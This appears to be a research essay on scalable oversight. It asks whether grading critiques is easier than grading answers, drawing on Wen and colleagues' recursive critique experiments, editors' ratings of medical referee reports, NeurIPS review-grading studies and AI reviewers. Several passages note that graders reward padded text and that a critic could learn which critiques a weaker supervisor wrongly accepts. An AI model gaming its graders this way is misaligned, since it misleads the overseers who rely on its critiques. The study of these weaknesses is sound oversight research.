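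People scored an average of 5.3 points higher than a lazy copier would have, whether they judged the model's answers or its critiques. So they seem to have been about equally good at improving on both, and those who judged critiques ended up slightly more accurate because the model's critiques were more accurate than its answers.

Wen and colleagues write that people consistently beat the AI outputs from the level below, but there are two exceptions. With the larger model in English, people judging critiques scored 64.06%, while the critiques they read were 65.62% accurate. With the smaller model in English, people at the third level scored 0.78 points below the critiques of critiques. Their accuracy fell by 3 points, but their confidence rose slightly, from 3.77 to 3.80.

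### Models checking models

The first version of the paper reported that AI systems were notably limited in higher-order criticism. The version of 30 May 2025 puts the earlier tests in an appendix and adds an experiment with a more favourable result.

In the older tests, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B critiqued their own answers on two sets of questions. The team kept only questions that a model sometimes got right, but less than 70% of the time. In three of the four combinations of model and question set, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points from the critique to the critique of critiques. Wen and colleagues suggest that models see too few critiques in training to be good at this.

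The new experiment uses separate models for the two roles. It works as follows:

1. A supervised model solves a mathematics problem several times and critiques its own work, up to a chosen level.
2. A critic model makes the final judgement. When it judges critiques, it picks the better critique and doesn't answer the problem itself, so this comes closer to critique grading than the human trials did.
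3. The team turns these judgements into preferences between answers and trains a reward model on them.
4. The reward model picks one answer from N attempts at each of 512 test problems.

The measure of success is *performance recovered*:

share of problems where the picked answer is right ÷ share where at least one of the N answers is right

For example, if at least one attempt is right on 80% of the problems and the reward model picks a right one on 60%, the score is 0.75. This separates the quality of the supervision from the ability of the supervised model, since no reward model can pick a right answer when every attempt is wrong. The team also gave all the Qwen2.5 models the same additional training, so that the main difference between them would be size.

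Higher-level critiques generally produced better supervision than direct critiques when the supervised model was larger than a 7-billion-parameter critic, but direct critiques worked better when the critic was the stronger model. The paper shows these results only in charts, so it is hard to say how large the advantage was. Wen and colleagues suggest that a strong model's critiques of itself contain information that a weaker critic can use, while a weak model's critiques may mislead a stronger critic that would have done better alone.

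This is the best evidence in the paper for grading critiques, because a supervisor of advanced AI is in the position of the weaker critic. It also makes the claim more conditional, since a critique helps when its author knows more than the grader and passes that knowledge on. Being one level up doesn't by itself make a critique easier to judge. Nothing in these trials rewarded the models for doing otherwise. The team used the reward model only to choose among finished answers and never trained a model to score well on it, so the supervised model couldn't learn which critiques a weaker critic would wrongly accept.

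## Medical journal editors who score referee reports

At many journals, editors score the reports that outside experts write on a manuscript, partly to decide which referees to ask again. The editor often knows less about the subject than the referee, and someone supervising an AI critic is in the same position. Researchers have checked these scores by sending referees manuscripts with known flaws and counting how many each referee reports, a check that Wen and colleagues' exam experiment did not allow. Referees with higher scores find more flaws, but the scores don't show how many flaws even the good referees miss.

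### Do the marks track flaw-finding?

The main evidence comes from *Reliability of Editors' Subjective Quality Ratings of Peer Reviews of Manuscripts* (Callaham, Baxt and colleagues, 1998), a study published in JAMA that followed editors at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* for three and a half years. The editors gave subjective ratings from 1 to 5 to 4,161 reviews, which 395 reviewers had written about 973 manuscripts.

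The intraclass correlation, which measures how much the marks within a group resemble each other, was 0.44 for reports by the same reviewer, 0.24 for reports marked by the same editor and 0.12 for reports on the same manuscript. So the marks depended more on who wrote the report than on who marked it or which paper it was about, as one would hope. These figures don't show whether two editors would give the same report the same mark.

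Callaham and colleagues attributed 20% of the variance to the reviewer, which is roughly the square of the intraclass correlation, 0.44. That looks too low, because an intraclass correlation is normally a share of the variance without being squared. In an earlier analysis of 2,220 reviews, printed in the Peer Review Congress's *1997 Abstracts*, Callaham and Waeckerle interpreted a similar correlation of 0.41 as 41% of the variance that remained after allowing for manuscripts and editors.

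Even on the higher reading, one mark is a noisy measure of a reviewer. An average is much better. If a single mark has reliability r, the average of k marks has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.44, this gives a reliability of 0.70 for three marks and 0.89 for ten, and the reviewers in the study had written about ten reports each. But some of the consistency may come from editors recognising a reviewer's name and marking their reputation rather than the report.

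As a test of flaw-finding, 124 of the reviewers reviewed a fictitious manuscript with flaws in it. Reviewers' average marks correlated at 0.53 with the number of flaws they reported. Highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones.

The marks account for 28% (0.53²) of the variation in flaws reported, leaving about 72% unexplained. Some of that comes from the test rather than the editors, because it used only one manuscript, and a good reviewer may be in a hurry that week or may not know the method. If the test had a reliability of 0.6 (an invented figure) and the average marks 0.89, the correlation without the noise in both would be about 0.53 / √(0.6 × 0.89) = 0.73, which would leave 47% unexplained.

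A supervisor who has only one critique to grade learns less from the mark. By the same arithmetic, a single mark would have had a correlation of about 0.37 with the number of flaws reported, explaining only 14% of the variation. A mark for the report that lists the flaws might do better, but the published correlation is between average marks and results on one separate test. It supports using marks to choose critics, but is much weaker evidence on whether to believe a particular critique. Callaham and Waeckerle similarly saw the marks as useful for dropping poor reviewers and recognising exemplary ones.

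### Agreement with the editor's decision

How often a reviewer's recommendations match the journal's final decisions is a poor substitute for editors' marks, though using it would save editors work because journals already have the records. In the 1998 study, this rate of agreement had a correlation of only 0.26 with the reviewer's average mark. The share of papers that a reviewer recommended accepting did little better, at −0.34, with more lenient reviewers tending to get somewhat lower marks. Callaham and colleagues found that neither statistic was a good guide to who would detect the flaws in the fictitious manuscript.

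An editor's decision often depends on things other than the quality of the review, as Callaham and Waeckerle pointed out in 1997. In their data, 49% of reviewers' recommendations matched the editor's decision. At a journal that rejects 80% of its papers, a reviewer who always recommends rejection without reading them will agree with the editor 80% of the time.

*Development and Validation of a Scoring Rubric for Editorial Evaluation* (Love, Messman and colleagues, 2024) piloted a rubric for scoring referee reports at a special issue of the *Western Journal of Emergency Medicine* on medical education, and used agreement with editorial decisions as evidence that the marks were valid. The editors had been using a five-point scale with labels only at its ends, and their marks had clustered around 4. The rubric describes what a report must contain to earn each mark. A good report shows what the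 paper is worth to readers and how it fits the literature, assesses the methods, and helps the authors improve. A report that earns a 5 could stand alone as the final evaluation of the paper.

The senior editor and one of three associate editors independently marked 90 reports, this time using the whole scale. Their marks were identical for 37.8% of the reports and one point apart for another 47.8%. Love and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.795 and call it excellent, but that is the reliability of the average of two editors' marks. Solving the formula above for one editor gives about 0.66.

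Reports with higher marks were also more likely to recommend what the journal eventually decided. The recommendation matched the decision in 10 of the 38 reports with average marks of 2.5 or less, and in all 7 of those with a 5. Love and colleagues take this to mean that editors value the reports that inform their decisions.

It could equally mean that editors give high marks to reports they agree with. The senior editor both marked the reports and made the formal decisions. When the team used both editors' marks together to predict whether a recommendation would match the decision, only the senior editor's marks were significant. Love and colleagues attribute this to the strong correlation between the two sets of marks, but we would also expect it if the senior editor favoured like-minded reports. The definition of a 5 also nearly guarantees some agreement, since a report that reaches a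 different verdict can't easily stand in for the final evaluation. The pilot had no planted flaws, so it can't show whether reviewers who find them get higher marks.

### The Review Quality Instrument

A more detailed approach is to ask the editor several questions about each report. The best-known set is the Review Quality Instrument (RQI), which van Rooyen, Black and Godlee developed for the British Medical Journal (BMJ) in the 1990s. Each item has a scale from 1 to 5. *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports* (Kowalczuk, Dudbridge and colleagues, 2015) used the version below on 800 referee reports.

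| Item | Mark of 1 | Mark of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Importance of the research question | No discussion | Extensive discussion |
| 2. Originality of the paper | No discussion | Extensive discussion, with references |
| 3. Strengths and weaknesses of the method | None clearly identified | Comprehensive |
| 4. Useful comments on writing, organisation, tables and figures | None | Extensive |
| 5. Constructiveness | Not constructive | Very constructive |
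| 6. Evidence from the paper to support the comments | For none of them | For all of them |
| 7. The author's interpretation of the results | No discussion | Extensive discussion |
| 8. Tone | Abusive | Courteous |

In version 4 of the instrument, the overall score is the average of the first seven items, without tone.

Most of these items reward a referee for discussing a topic, whether or not the referee is right about it. Suppose two referees report on a trial that assigned patients to treatments by the day of the week. Referee A discusses every topic at length and quotes the paper throughout, but wrongly calls the randomisation sound and objects to a statistical test that was correct. This report might get a 4 on all seven items, for a score of 4.0. Referee B writes only that assignment by weekday isn't random, cites the sentence that describes it, and suggests how to repair the analysis.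 B has found the paper's fatal flaw, but might get 1, 1, 2, 1, 3, 5 and 1, for a score of 2.0.

Item 3 comes closest to measuring whether a referee found real flaws, but an editor can only tell whether the weaknesses are real by knowing the method and checking the paper. Item 6 covers evidence, but a referee can quote a paper accurately and still misunderstand it. Kowalczuk and colleagues acknowledge that the RQI measures how detailed and thorough a report is, not whether its criticism is valid or whether the referee recognised the flaws. They write that judging this takes specialist knowledge. Editors rely on referees partly because they don't have that knowledge for every paper.

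Researchers often call the RQI a validated instrument. According to Superchi, González and colleagues (2019), in *Tools used to assess the quality of peer review reports*, validating such tools has meant asking editors and researchers whether the questions looked sensible and covered the right topics. Researchers also tested whether scores were related to things like a reviewer's training in statistics. In van Rooyen's early data, reported in the Peer Review Congress abstracts, reviewers trained in epidemiology or statistics scored a quarter of a standard deviation higher. That is mild evidence that the scores reflect competence, but it doesn't show whether the criticisms were correct.

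Superchi and colleagues found 24 tools for grading referee reports, and none came with a definition of quality. Of the 18 tools with more than one item, 11 covered how detailed or thorough the comments were, and one covered whether the referee had commented on the statistical methods.

*Quality Assessment of Reviewers' Reports Using a Simple Instrument* (Landkroon, Euser and colleagues, 2006) tested a five-point scale on 247 reviews at the *Dutch Journal of Medicine*. A review can get the lowest mark for a faulty evaluation, which the scale describes as one that "totally disagrees with the opinion of other reviewers and editor". The scale could therefore penalise a referee for being the only one to notice a fatal error.

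### How well editors agree on a report

Superchi and colleagues list the developers' figures for the RQI, which were high: a weighted kappa of 0.83 between raters and a Cronbach's alpha of 0.84. Unlike plain kappa, weighted kappa penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. Cronbach's alpha measures whether the items rise and fall together. A high alpha suggests that they measure something in common, but this could simply be how much the referee wrote.

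Later users mostly found less agreement. The table gives their results and those for other instruments, including a seven-item scale that Feurer and colleagues piloted in 1994 for a radiology journal. The measures differ, so small gaps between rows don't mean much.

| Instrument and study | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|
| RQI version 3.2, developers | 0.83 (weighted kappa) |
| RQI version 4, two editors | 0.38 to 0.67, depending on the item (weighted kappa) |
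| RQI, Kowalczuk and colleagues, no prior discussion | Generally around 0.4 or higher (weighted kappa) |
| Seven-item scale, Feurer and colleagues | 0.84 (intraclass correlation) |
| Five-point scale, Landkroon and colleagues | 0.62 (intraclass correlation) |
| 2024 rubric, Love and colleagues | 0.795 for two editors' average, about 0.66 for one (intraclass correlation) |

Kowalczuk and colleagues had two senior editorial staff mark every report. For the first two journals, the raters did not formally discuss how to use the instrument. Before marking reports from a third journal, they decided together what each score should mean. Agreement between their scores then improved on six of the eight items, though it stayed in the moderate range. This suggests that discussion helps, but by then the raters also had more practice and were reading reports for a different journal.

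Feurer and colleagues' result looks better than most. They also compared an editor's grades with the editor-in-chief's and found a rank correlation of 0.94. But that comparison involved only two people, and it tested whether they agreed with each other, so both could be wrong about the same reports.

Discussion between editors is of limited help for the same reason. If two editors agree that "comprehensive" means at least five comments on the method, their marks for Referee A will be more consistent, but they will be no better at showing whether the referee is right about the paper.

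### Nine planted errors

A large BMJ trial measured both the scores that reviews received and the errors they caught. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues disguised three published papers, each reporting a randomised trial of a way to organise clinical work, and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. The reviewers knew the papers were part of a study. Two editors scored each review with the RQI, and two researchers who didn't know who had written it counted the major errors it reported.

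The researchers agreed far more closely on the error counts (intraclass correlation 0.91) than the editors did on the RQI scores (0.65). OpenAI's contractors likewise agreed much more about whether a critique named a known bug than about its other qualities. A grader who has a list of real flaws can do much of the grading by checking whether the critique mentions them.

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, a later analysis of the 607 reviewers, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report that reviewers caught an average of only 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in the three papers, or 29% to 33%. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation and were particularly likely to miss errors concerning the study's context.

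An earlier BMJ test had a similar result. Godlee, Gale and Martyn put eight weaknesses into a paper. The 221 reviewers who responded commented on a median of two, according to the Peer Review Congress abstracts, and none commented on more than five.

These figures may understate what reviewers noticed. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer from one such BMJ test recalled listing three fatal flaws, calling the paper unpublishable, and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted fuller comments. That is a sensible way to review a hopeless paper, but the test would score it as missing five of eight errors. Schroter and colleagues accept that some of their reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough to reject the paper.

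Early stopping can't be the whole explanation. Reviewers who did not reject the papers had no reason to stop looking for problems, yet they found fewer errors than those who rejected them. Fewer than 40% of them reported the biased randomisation, compared with over 60% of those who recommended rejection.

Reviews of the first paper averaged 2.71 out of 5 on the RQI. An editor can tell from that score that a report is middling, but not that it misses about six of the nine major errors. The correlation of 0.53 in the 1998 study has the same limitation. A correlation doesn't depend on the average level, so it would have been the same if every reviewer had found three more flaws. Editors can therefore rank their reviewers fairly well without knowing how much all of them miss. Even a reviewer who found twice the average number of errors in the first BMJ paper would have missed almost four of the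 nine.

Comparing several reports on the same paper helps only when the referees miss different things. If nobody notices an error in the study, every report will look complete when compared with the others.

The trial also shows how hard it is to interpret a change in scores. One group of reviewers received a self-taught training package before the second paper, and reported an average of 3.14 major errors, against 2.13 in the untrained group. Their RQI score was 2.85, against 2.56. The trained group therefore found 47% more major errors, but its score was only 0.29 higher, and Schroter and colleagues had decided in advance that a difference of less than 0.4 would not matter to an editor.

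The RQI scores did reflect the improvement. They had a standard deviation of 0.73, so they rose by about 0.4 standard deviations. *Keep calm and carry on*, a later paper on the failings of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the errors found in the first paper, which would make the rise in errors found about 0.5 standard deviations. The two gains were similar relative to the usual spread, but an editor who had only the scores could not have known that reviewers were finding one more major error per paper. Neither gain was clearly present on the third paper, about six months after the training, and earlier trials of written feedback from editors had also found no effect on review quality.

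### Agreement about papers

People who mark referee reports agree with each other (an intraclass correlation of about 0.65) much more than referees agree about the papers themselves. Kravitz, Franks and colleagues (2010), in *Editorial Peer Reviewers' Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, analysed 5,881 reviews of 2,264 manuscripts at the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*. Agreement among reviewers of the same manuscript on whether to reject it had a kappa of 0.11 and an intraclass correlation of 0.17. Kravitz and colleagues calculate that a journal would need 18 reviewers per manuscript for its recommendations to reach a reliability of 0.8.

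Recommendations by the same reviewer resembled each other (intraclass correlation 0.23) more than different reviewers' recommendations on the same manuscript did, so a reviewer's general severity mattered more than the paper. When editors at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* scored referee reports, the correlation was 0.44 for the reviewer who wrote the reports and 0.24 for the editor who scored them. The editor's identity mattered less than the reviewer's, which is encouraging for critique grading because it suggests that marks for critiques depend less on who the grader is.

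The comparison isn't fair, though. Kravitz and colleagues studied whether nearly 3,000 reviewers, who may never have discussed their standards, chose to reject papers. In the studies of marks, a few editors who often worked together scored reports on finer scales. Editors may also have picked a paper's referees for their different expertise, which would make some disagreement useful. And two people can agree that a report is thorough without reading the paper, but they have to weigh the paper's flaws to agree on whether to reject it.

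Editors still relied heavily on the recommendations. They rejected 88% of manuscripts when all the reviewers recommended rejection and 20% when none did. Kravitz and colleagues suggest that journals could stop asking for a recommendation and have referees concentrate on strengths, weaknesses and possible improvements, which would leave the editor only the critique to judge. They didn't examine the written comments, so their study doesn't show whether editors would make more reliable decisions that way.

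## Researchers grade each other's reviews at NeurIPS 2022

Large numbers of researchers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, have graded both papers and reviews, and they disagreed about reviews roughly as much as about papers. Medical editors had agreed about referee reports far more than referees agreed about papers, but that comparison wasn't fair, and the NeurIPS one is closer. The NeurIPS researchers also gave higher marks to reviews padded with empty text, and authors gave lower marks to reviews that recommended rejecting their work.

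### The volunteers and what they graded

Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, had 7,740 volunteers grade 9,870 reviews from the 2022 conference, for a total of 24,638 evaluations. The volunteers came from four groups:

- 493 *meta-reviewers*, who oversee the reviewing of many papers, graded the reviews of one of those papers.
- 2,395 *reviewers* graded other people's reviews of a paper they had also reviewed.
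- 3,429 *authors* graded the reviews of up to two of their own papers.
- 1,423 *external reviewers* graded the reviews of a paper in their field that they had not handled.

Everyone received the paper along with the reviews and gave each review an overall mark from 1 to 7. A 1 was for a generic or dismissive review, a 4 for an acceptable one in which nothing stood out, and a 7 for one that substantially improved the paper or gave crucial information for the decision. The volunteers also rated, from −2 to 2, how far they agreed with four statements:

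- *Understanding:* the review shows an adequate understanding of the paper.
- *Coverage:* the review deals with everything that a review should.
- *Substantiation:* the review supports its evaluations well.
- *Constructiveness:* the authors can use the comments to improve their work.

A review met the "coverage" criterion by commenting on the paper's soundness, presentation, contribution, strengths and weaknesses, so it could do well on coverage while missing a fatal error. The substantiation criterion comes closest to measuring validity, because the instructions said that objective arguments should be correct, but it also covered whether reviewers gave reasons for their opinions. The papers had no planted flaws, so the study can show whether graders were biased or inconsistent, but not how often they were right.

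The team wanted to know whether such marks are good enough for two common uses. Conferences use them to reward good reviewers, and researchers use them to test whether a change to peer review has worked, as in the BMJ's trial of reviewer training.

### Padded reviews

For a randomised trial, the team took one review of each of ten papers and padded it by hand, raising the average length from 268 words to 755 without adding anything of substance. They repeated the summary in other sections, copied in material from the paper's abstract, turned headings into introductory sentences, and wrote out ratings that the reviewer had already given in a multiple-choice field. In one review, they added "the second con in my opinion" before a complaint about training efficiency.

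Each of 458 external reviewers then graded either the original or the padded version of one review, chosen at random. The originals averaged 3.73 out of 7 and the padded versions 4.29. If we pick one grader of each version at random, the padded version has the higher mark 64% of the time, counting ties as half.

The largest effect was on coverage, which rose by 0.83 points on its five-point scale. That rise might be defensible on a literal reading of the criterion, because the padded text commented on soundness and presentation at more length. The padding contained no new evidence, so the 0.31-point rise in substantiation is hard to defend.

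Ten reviews is a small sample, but the effect is too large to be explained by chance differences between the graders. The graders had not reviewed these papers, and people who knew a paper better might have noticed the padding more easily. But this padding was crude, and a skilled writer could make it much harder to notice.

Length can ordinarily be a useful clue to a review's quality for a busy grader, because a reviewer who writes 755 words has often found more to say than one who writes 268. It becomes a bad clue once critics gain from higher marks, because adding words is much easier than finding flaws, and an AI critic can add them with almost no effort.

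Warning graders about length might help. *ProReviewer* (2026) has annotators compare pairs of reviews and instructs them to ignore length. Goldberg and colleagues' volunteers had no such instruction. Repeating the trial with the warning for half of the graders would show whether it works.

### Authors as graders

Authors know their papers better than anyone, which should make them good at noticing when a review is wrong. They also want their papers accepted. Several earlier studies had found that authors give higher marks to favourable reviews, but those reviews might simply have been better. Goldberg and colleagues therefore compared pairs of reviews, one recommending acceptance and one recommending rejection, that met three conditions:

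1. The same author had graded both, and both were about the same paper.
2. The longer review was at most 1.5 times as long as the shorter one.
3. At least two people other than the authors had graded each review, and their average marks for the two were within a point of each other.

In the 418 qualifying pairs, authors scored the review recommending rejection 1.41 points lower on average. The table shows this alongside the effect of padding.

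| Mark | Gain from padding | Gain from recommending acceptance (authors' marks) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 7) | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Understanding (−2 to 2) | 0.25 | 1.12 |
| Coverage (−2 to 2) | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Substantiation (−2 to 2) | 0.31 | 1.28 |
| Constructiveness (−2 to 2) | 0.37 | 1.15 |

The matching isn't perfect, because the third condition allows the favourable review to be scored up to a point higher by other graders. But even if every favourable review had been a full point better, 0.4 points of the difference would remain. The other three groups showed no strong tendency to prefer favourable reviews.

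Authors may sometimes spot a misreading that everybody else misses, which would justify a lower mark for understanding or substantiation. But this is a weaker explanation for why they also marked unfavourable reviews 1.15 points lower for constructiveness, since an outsider can judge that about as well as an author can. They had nothing to gain from the low marks, which had no effect on whether the conference accepted their papers.

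This is a reason to be cautious about the reactions to OpenAI's code reviewer, over 80% of which were positive. Many presumably came from people whose code it had criticised, who may prefer a lenient reviewer. Goldberg and colleagues raise a similar concern about a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues, in which authors found GPT-4's reviews of their papers more helpful than some human reviews. Those ratings could partly reflect how favourable or how long the GPT-4 reviews were.

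### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS has twice measured how much its reviewers disagree about papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the first experiment, which Cortes and Lawrence ran as chairs of the 2014 conference. They sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed on 43 (25.9%) of the 166 papers that completed the process, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would have disagreed on 37.5%.

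The conference had grown more than fivefold by 2021, when its chairs repeated the experiment. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%, where random decisions would have given 35.1%. The 23.0% figure counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Without those papers, the rate is 26.6%. Again, about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the review had been rerun. In both years, the kappa for the two committees' decisions was about a third.

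Much of this disagreement was about borderline papers. The 2021 disagreement rate falls from 23.0% to 16.0% if we count a narrow acceptance as consistent with a rejection, and a narrow rejection as consistent with an acceptance. After the chairs responsible for the disputed papers saw the other committee's reviews, they said in 48% of their responses that the paper could have gone either way. They stood by their own committee's decision in 45% and preferred the other committee's in only 7%.

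In some cases, however, one committee found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. On 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite verdicts even though each was unanimous. A supervisor who saw only one of those committees would have seen no sign of disagreement.

The 2021 experiment may slightly exaggerate the disagreement. Researchers whose papers were duplicated had to answer two sets of reviews, and some put more effort into the copy that seemed more likely to succeed. For 50 papers, they replied only to the reviews of the copy with the higher average score.

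More consistent decisions wouldn't necessarily be better ones. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting papers based on how many references they list. They also compared the 2014 scores with the papers' citation counts seven years later. The correlation was 0.05 for accepted papers, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 for the rejected papers they could trace. Citations are a poor measure of quality, but they provide a check other than agreement between reviewers, and the 2022 study of reviews had no such check.

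### Ranking reviews and ranking papers

Goldberg and colleagues measured agreement about reviews by taking every case in which two people had graded the same two reviews and checking whether both people ranked the reviews in the same order. Excluding ties, the two graders disagreed in 28% to 32% of cases, depending on the criterion. Random grades would produce disagreement in 50% of cases. An analysis of NeurIPS 2016 used the same method on papers and found disagreement in 25% to 30% of cases.

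On this measure, reviews were no easier to judge than papers. This comparison is fairer than the one between medical editors and referees, because here both groups of judges came from the same research community and neither was a small team with shared habits.

But rankings hide one source of inconsistency, which is that some graders are harsher than others. A grader who marks every review a point lower than everyone else does still puts the reviews in the same order. This harshness matters when two critics have different graders, as they would in most schemes for rewarding reviewers.

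### How many graders a review needs

Goldberg and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that separates harshness from other disagreement. Cortes and Lawrence had used the same model for papers in 2014. It treats a mark as the sum of three parts:

mark = shared quality + grader's leniency + personal opinion

Shared quality is the part of a mark that all graders of a review have in common. Leniency is how far a grader's marks are above or below average across everything they grade. Personal opinion is whatever is left, including carelessness. The model estimates how much each part varies, and the reliability of a single mark is the share of total variance that comes from shared quality.

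If we set the variance of shared quality to 1, the variance for a meta-reviewer grading a review is 0.458 for leniency and 1.467 for personal opinion. The reliability of one mark is therefore

1 / (1 + 0.458 + 1.467) ≈ 0.34

For a reviewer grading a paper in 2014, it is

1 / (1 + 0.19 + 1.01) ≈ 0.45

As with the medical editors' marks, an average over several graders is more reliable. The formula used there, known as the Spearman-Brown formula, also gives the number of independent graders, k, needed to reach a reliability of 0.8, a common target, when a single mark has reliability r:

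k = 4(1 − r) / r

| Who grades what | Variance from leniency | Variance from personal opinion | Reliability of one mark | Graders needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-reviewer, a review | 0.458 | 1.467 | 0.34 | 8 |
| External reviewer, a review | 0.441 | 1.467 | 0.34 | 8 |
| Author, a review | 0.780 | 1.467 | 0.31 | 9 |
| Reviewer, a paper (2014) | 0.19 | 1.01 | 0.45 | 5 |

So a dependable grade takes about eight people for a review and about five for a paper. Each review in 2022 received an average of 2.5 grades from volunteers, for a combined reliability of about 0.56. The medical editors were much more reliable, at about 0.65 for a single grade, but they were small teams working for one journal.

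If a conference knows how lenient each grader is, it can close part of the gap by adjusting the grades. NeurIPS chairs have long adjusted paper scores this way. If the adjustment were perfect, six graders would be enough for a review and about four for a paper.

High reliability wouldn't guarantee that the grades were right, because "shared quality" includes any bias that graders have in common. If all graders like long reviews, the model counts length as quality. In the fitted model, shared quality has a standard deviation of 0.76 points, so the 0.56 points gained from padding would lift a review from the median to about the 77th percentile. Adding more graders would measure that advantage more precisely but would not remove it.

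### Why the gap between eight and five is uncertain

The figure of five graders per paper is probably too low. If the 2014 model were right, the average scores of two independent committees of three reviewers each would have had a correlation of about 0.75 after adjusting for leniency, but the actual correlation was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence consider this consistent with their model's prediction of 0.50, but that prediction is for two single scores, not two averages.

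If we work backwards from 0.55 with the Spearman-Brown formula, one reviewer's mark has a reliability of only 0.29, and a paper would then need about ten reviewers. In the 2021 experiment, the two committees' average initial scores had a correlation of 0.575. If we again assume three reviewers per committee, one reviewer's mark has a reliability of about 0.31, and a paper would need nine reviewers.

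That would make papers slightly harder to grade consistently than reviews, but this comparison isn't fair either, because the figure of eight graders for a review comes from the same kind of model and may also be too optimistic. Having two independent panels grade the same set of NeurIPS reviews would settle the question, but nobody has done this. The safest reading is that grading a review is about as unreliable as grading a paper, which still counts against the hope that critiques would be clearly easier to grade.

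There are other reasons not to rely on the exact numbers. Volunteers graded reviews from 1 to 7, while reviewers grade papers from 1 to 10, and the volunteers knew they were in an experiment. *Peer reviews of peer reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, reports that they were unpaid. About 60% of the conference's meta-reviewers took part in that role, compared with 23% of its reviewers, and people who volunteer for extra grading may be more careful than most.

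The grades also had no consequences. People might try harder if a colleague's award depended on the grades they gave, but they would also have a reason to cheat. Goldberg and colleagues mention that groups of researchers have already conspired to give each other's papers good reviews, and the same could happen with grades for reviews.

### Disagreement over the criteria

Two graders can agree about every detail of a review and still give it different overall marks, because one cares more about evidence and the other about helpful suggestions. To see how much this mattered, Goldberg and colleagues fitted a rule that predicts the overall mark from the four criteria and never lowers its prediction when a criterion score rises. The predictions were off from the actual marks by about 0.45 points on average. A similar rule for papers at the same conference was off by 0.40 points, after rescaling.

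Leniency and personal opinion together move a typical mark by about 0.84 points in the fitted model. So graders seem to have disagreed mostly about how well a review met the criteria, and less about how to weigh them. This inference is rough, because a grader who likes a review overall may raise all four scores to match. Something like this seems to have happened in the padding trial, where useless text raised even the marks for understanding.

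If people interpret the criteria differently, better definitions should help. In *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026) had annotators grade the same 30 reviews under two guidelines. The older one, by Ebrahimi and colleagues, has 12 aspects and an overall score. Two experts using it reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46 for overall quality, but agreed very poorly on the separate aspects. Alpha was highest for the tone of the review, at 0.27, and lowest for fairness, at −0.32 (a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance). For factuality, the aspect closest to validity, it was −0.07.

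Kuznetsov and colleagues report an average of 0.18 for the 12 aspects. Their individual figures give that average only if the minus signs are ignored; otherwise they average about zero.

Alpha was much higher with their own guideline, at 0.62 for how many aspects of the paper a review discusses, 0.53 for whether authors can act on its comments, and 0.49 for whether the comments point to specific parts of the paper. The guideline has three other scores, but alpha isn't informative for them because over 90% of the reviews got the same mark.

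The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. Two of the three annotators had written the guideline, and they refined it by grading the same 30 reviews and discussing the unclear cases. A fair test would use new reviews and annotators who had no part in writing the guideline.

The new guideline's criteria are also easier to apply. An annotator can count the topics that a review discusses, or see that it mentions Table 2, without deciding whether its complaint about Table 2 is correct. Kuznetsov and colleagues chose their criteria partly because a third party can assess them from the text of the review. That makes sense for comparing thousands of reviews across years, but a fluent review full of false criticisms could score well on all three criteria.

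In *TADDLE*, Duan and Li (2026) collected AI-written reviews of machine learning papers and gave expert graders a manual describing each of five quality levels. The graders consulted the reviewed paper when they assessed factual claims. Any review with a mark below 4 counted as deficient, and the grader had to say which of six defects it had.

Two people independently graded 90 of these reviews. Their overall marks had a weighted kappa of 0.73, and 97% of the pairs were within a point of each other. On whether a review was deficient, kappa was 0.64. They agreed far more than the volunteers at NeurIPS did, and the detailed manual may be part of the reason. But Duan and Li had also told the models to play particular reviewers, and six of the nine roles included a deliberate fault, such as misreading trends in figures. Such reviews probably vary more in quality than ordinary ones, which makes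 it easier for graders to agree.

Agreement also depended heavily on the defect. The table leaves out two defects that were too rare to measure well.

| Defect in the review | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Unprofessional or hostile language | 0.94 |
| Claims without support | 0.70 |
| Bias | 0.55 |
| Misreading the paper | 0.38 |

Graders agreed almost perfectly about rudeness, which they could see in the review itself. They agreed least about whether the review had misread the paper, which is what a supervisor most needs to know about a critique. Even with a clear definition of "misreading", a grader still has to find the relevant passage and understand it. Grading one criticism at a time, as pairs of scientists did for 908 criticisms in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), at least narrows down where to look.

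## Scientists grade 2,960 criticisms of Nature-family papers

For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues had 45 scientists grade individual criticisms that people and AI models had made of 82 papers. The scientists thought most of the criticisms were correct, but often disagreed about which ones were wrong. The best AI reviewer had a higher share of good criticisms than each paper's best human reviewer, but made fewer of them.

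### Three questions about each criticism

The papers came from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*, which had published the referees' reports. The team split each first-round report into individual criticisms. Three AI reviewers, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, reviewed the same manuscripts. They could open the supplementary files, run the authors' code and search the web, except for the publishers' sites. Each could raise up to five criticisms, starting with the most significant, and had to quote evidence for them.

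Scientists from the paper's own subfield then answered up to three questions about each criticism:

1. *Correctness.* Is the main point correct and clearly stated? Any slight doubt counts as a no.
2. *Significance.* Does it concern a significant aspect of the paper? The options are significant, marginally significant (a typo, for example) and not significant, which means the review would be better without it.
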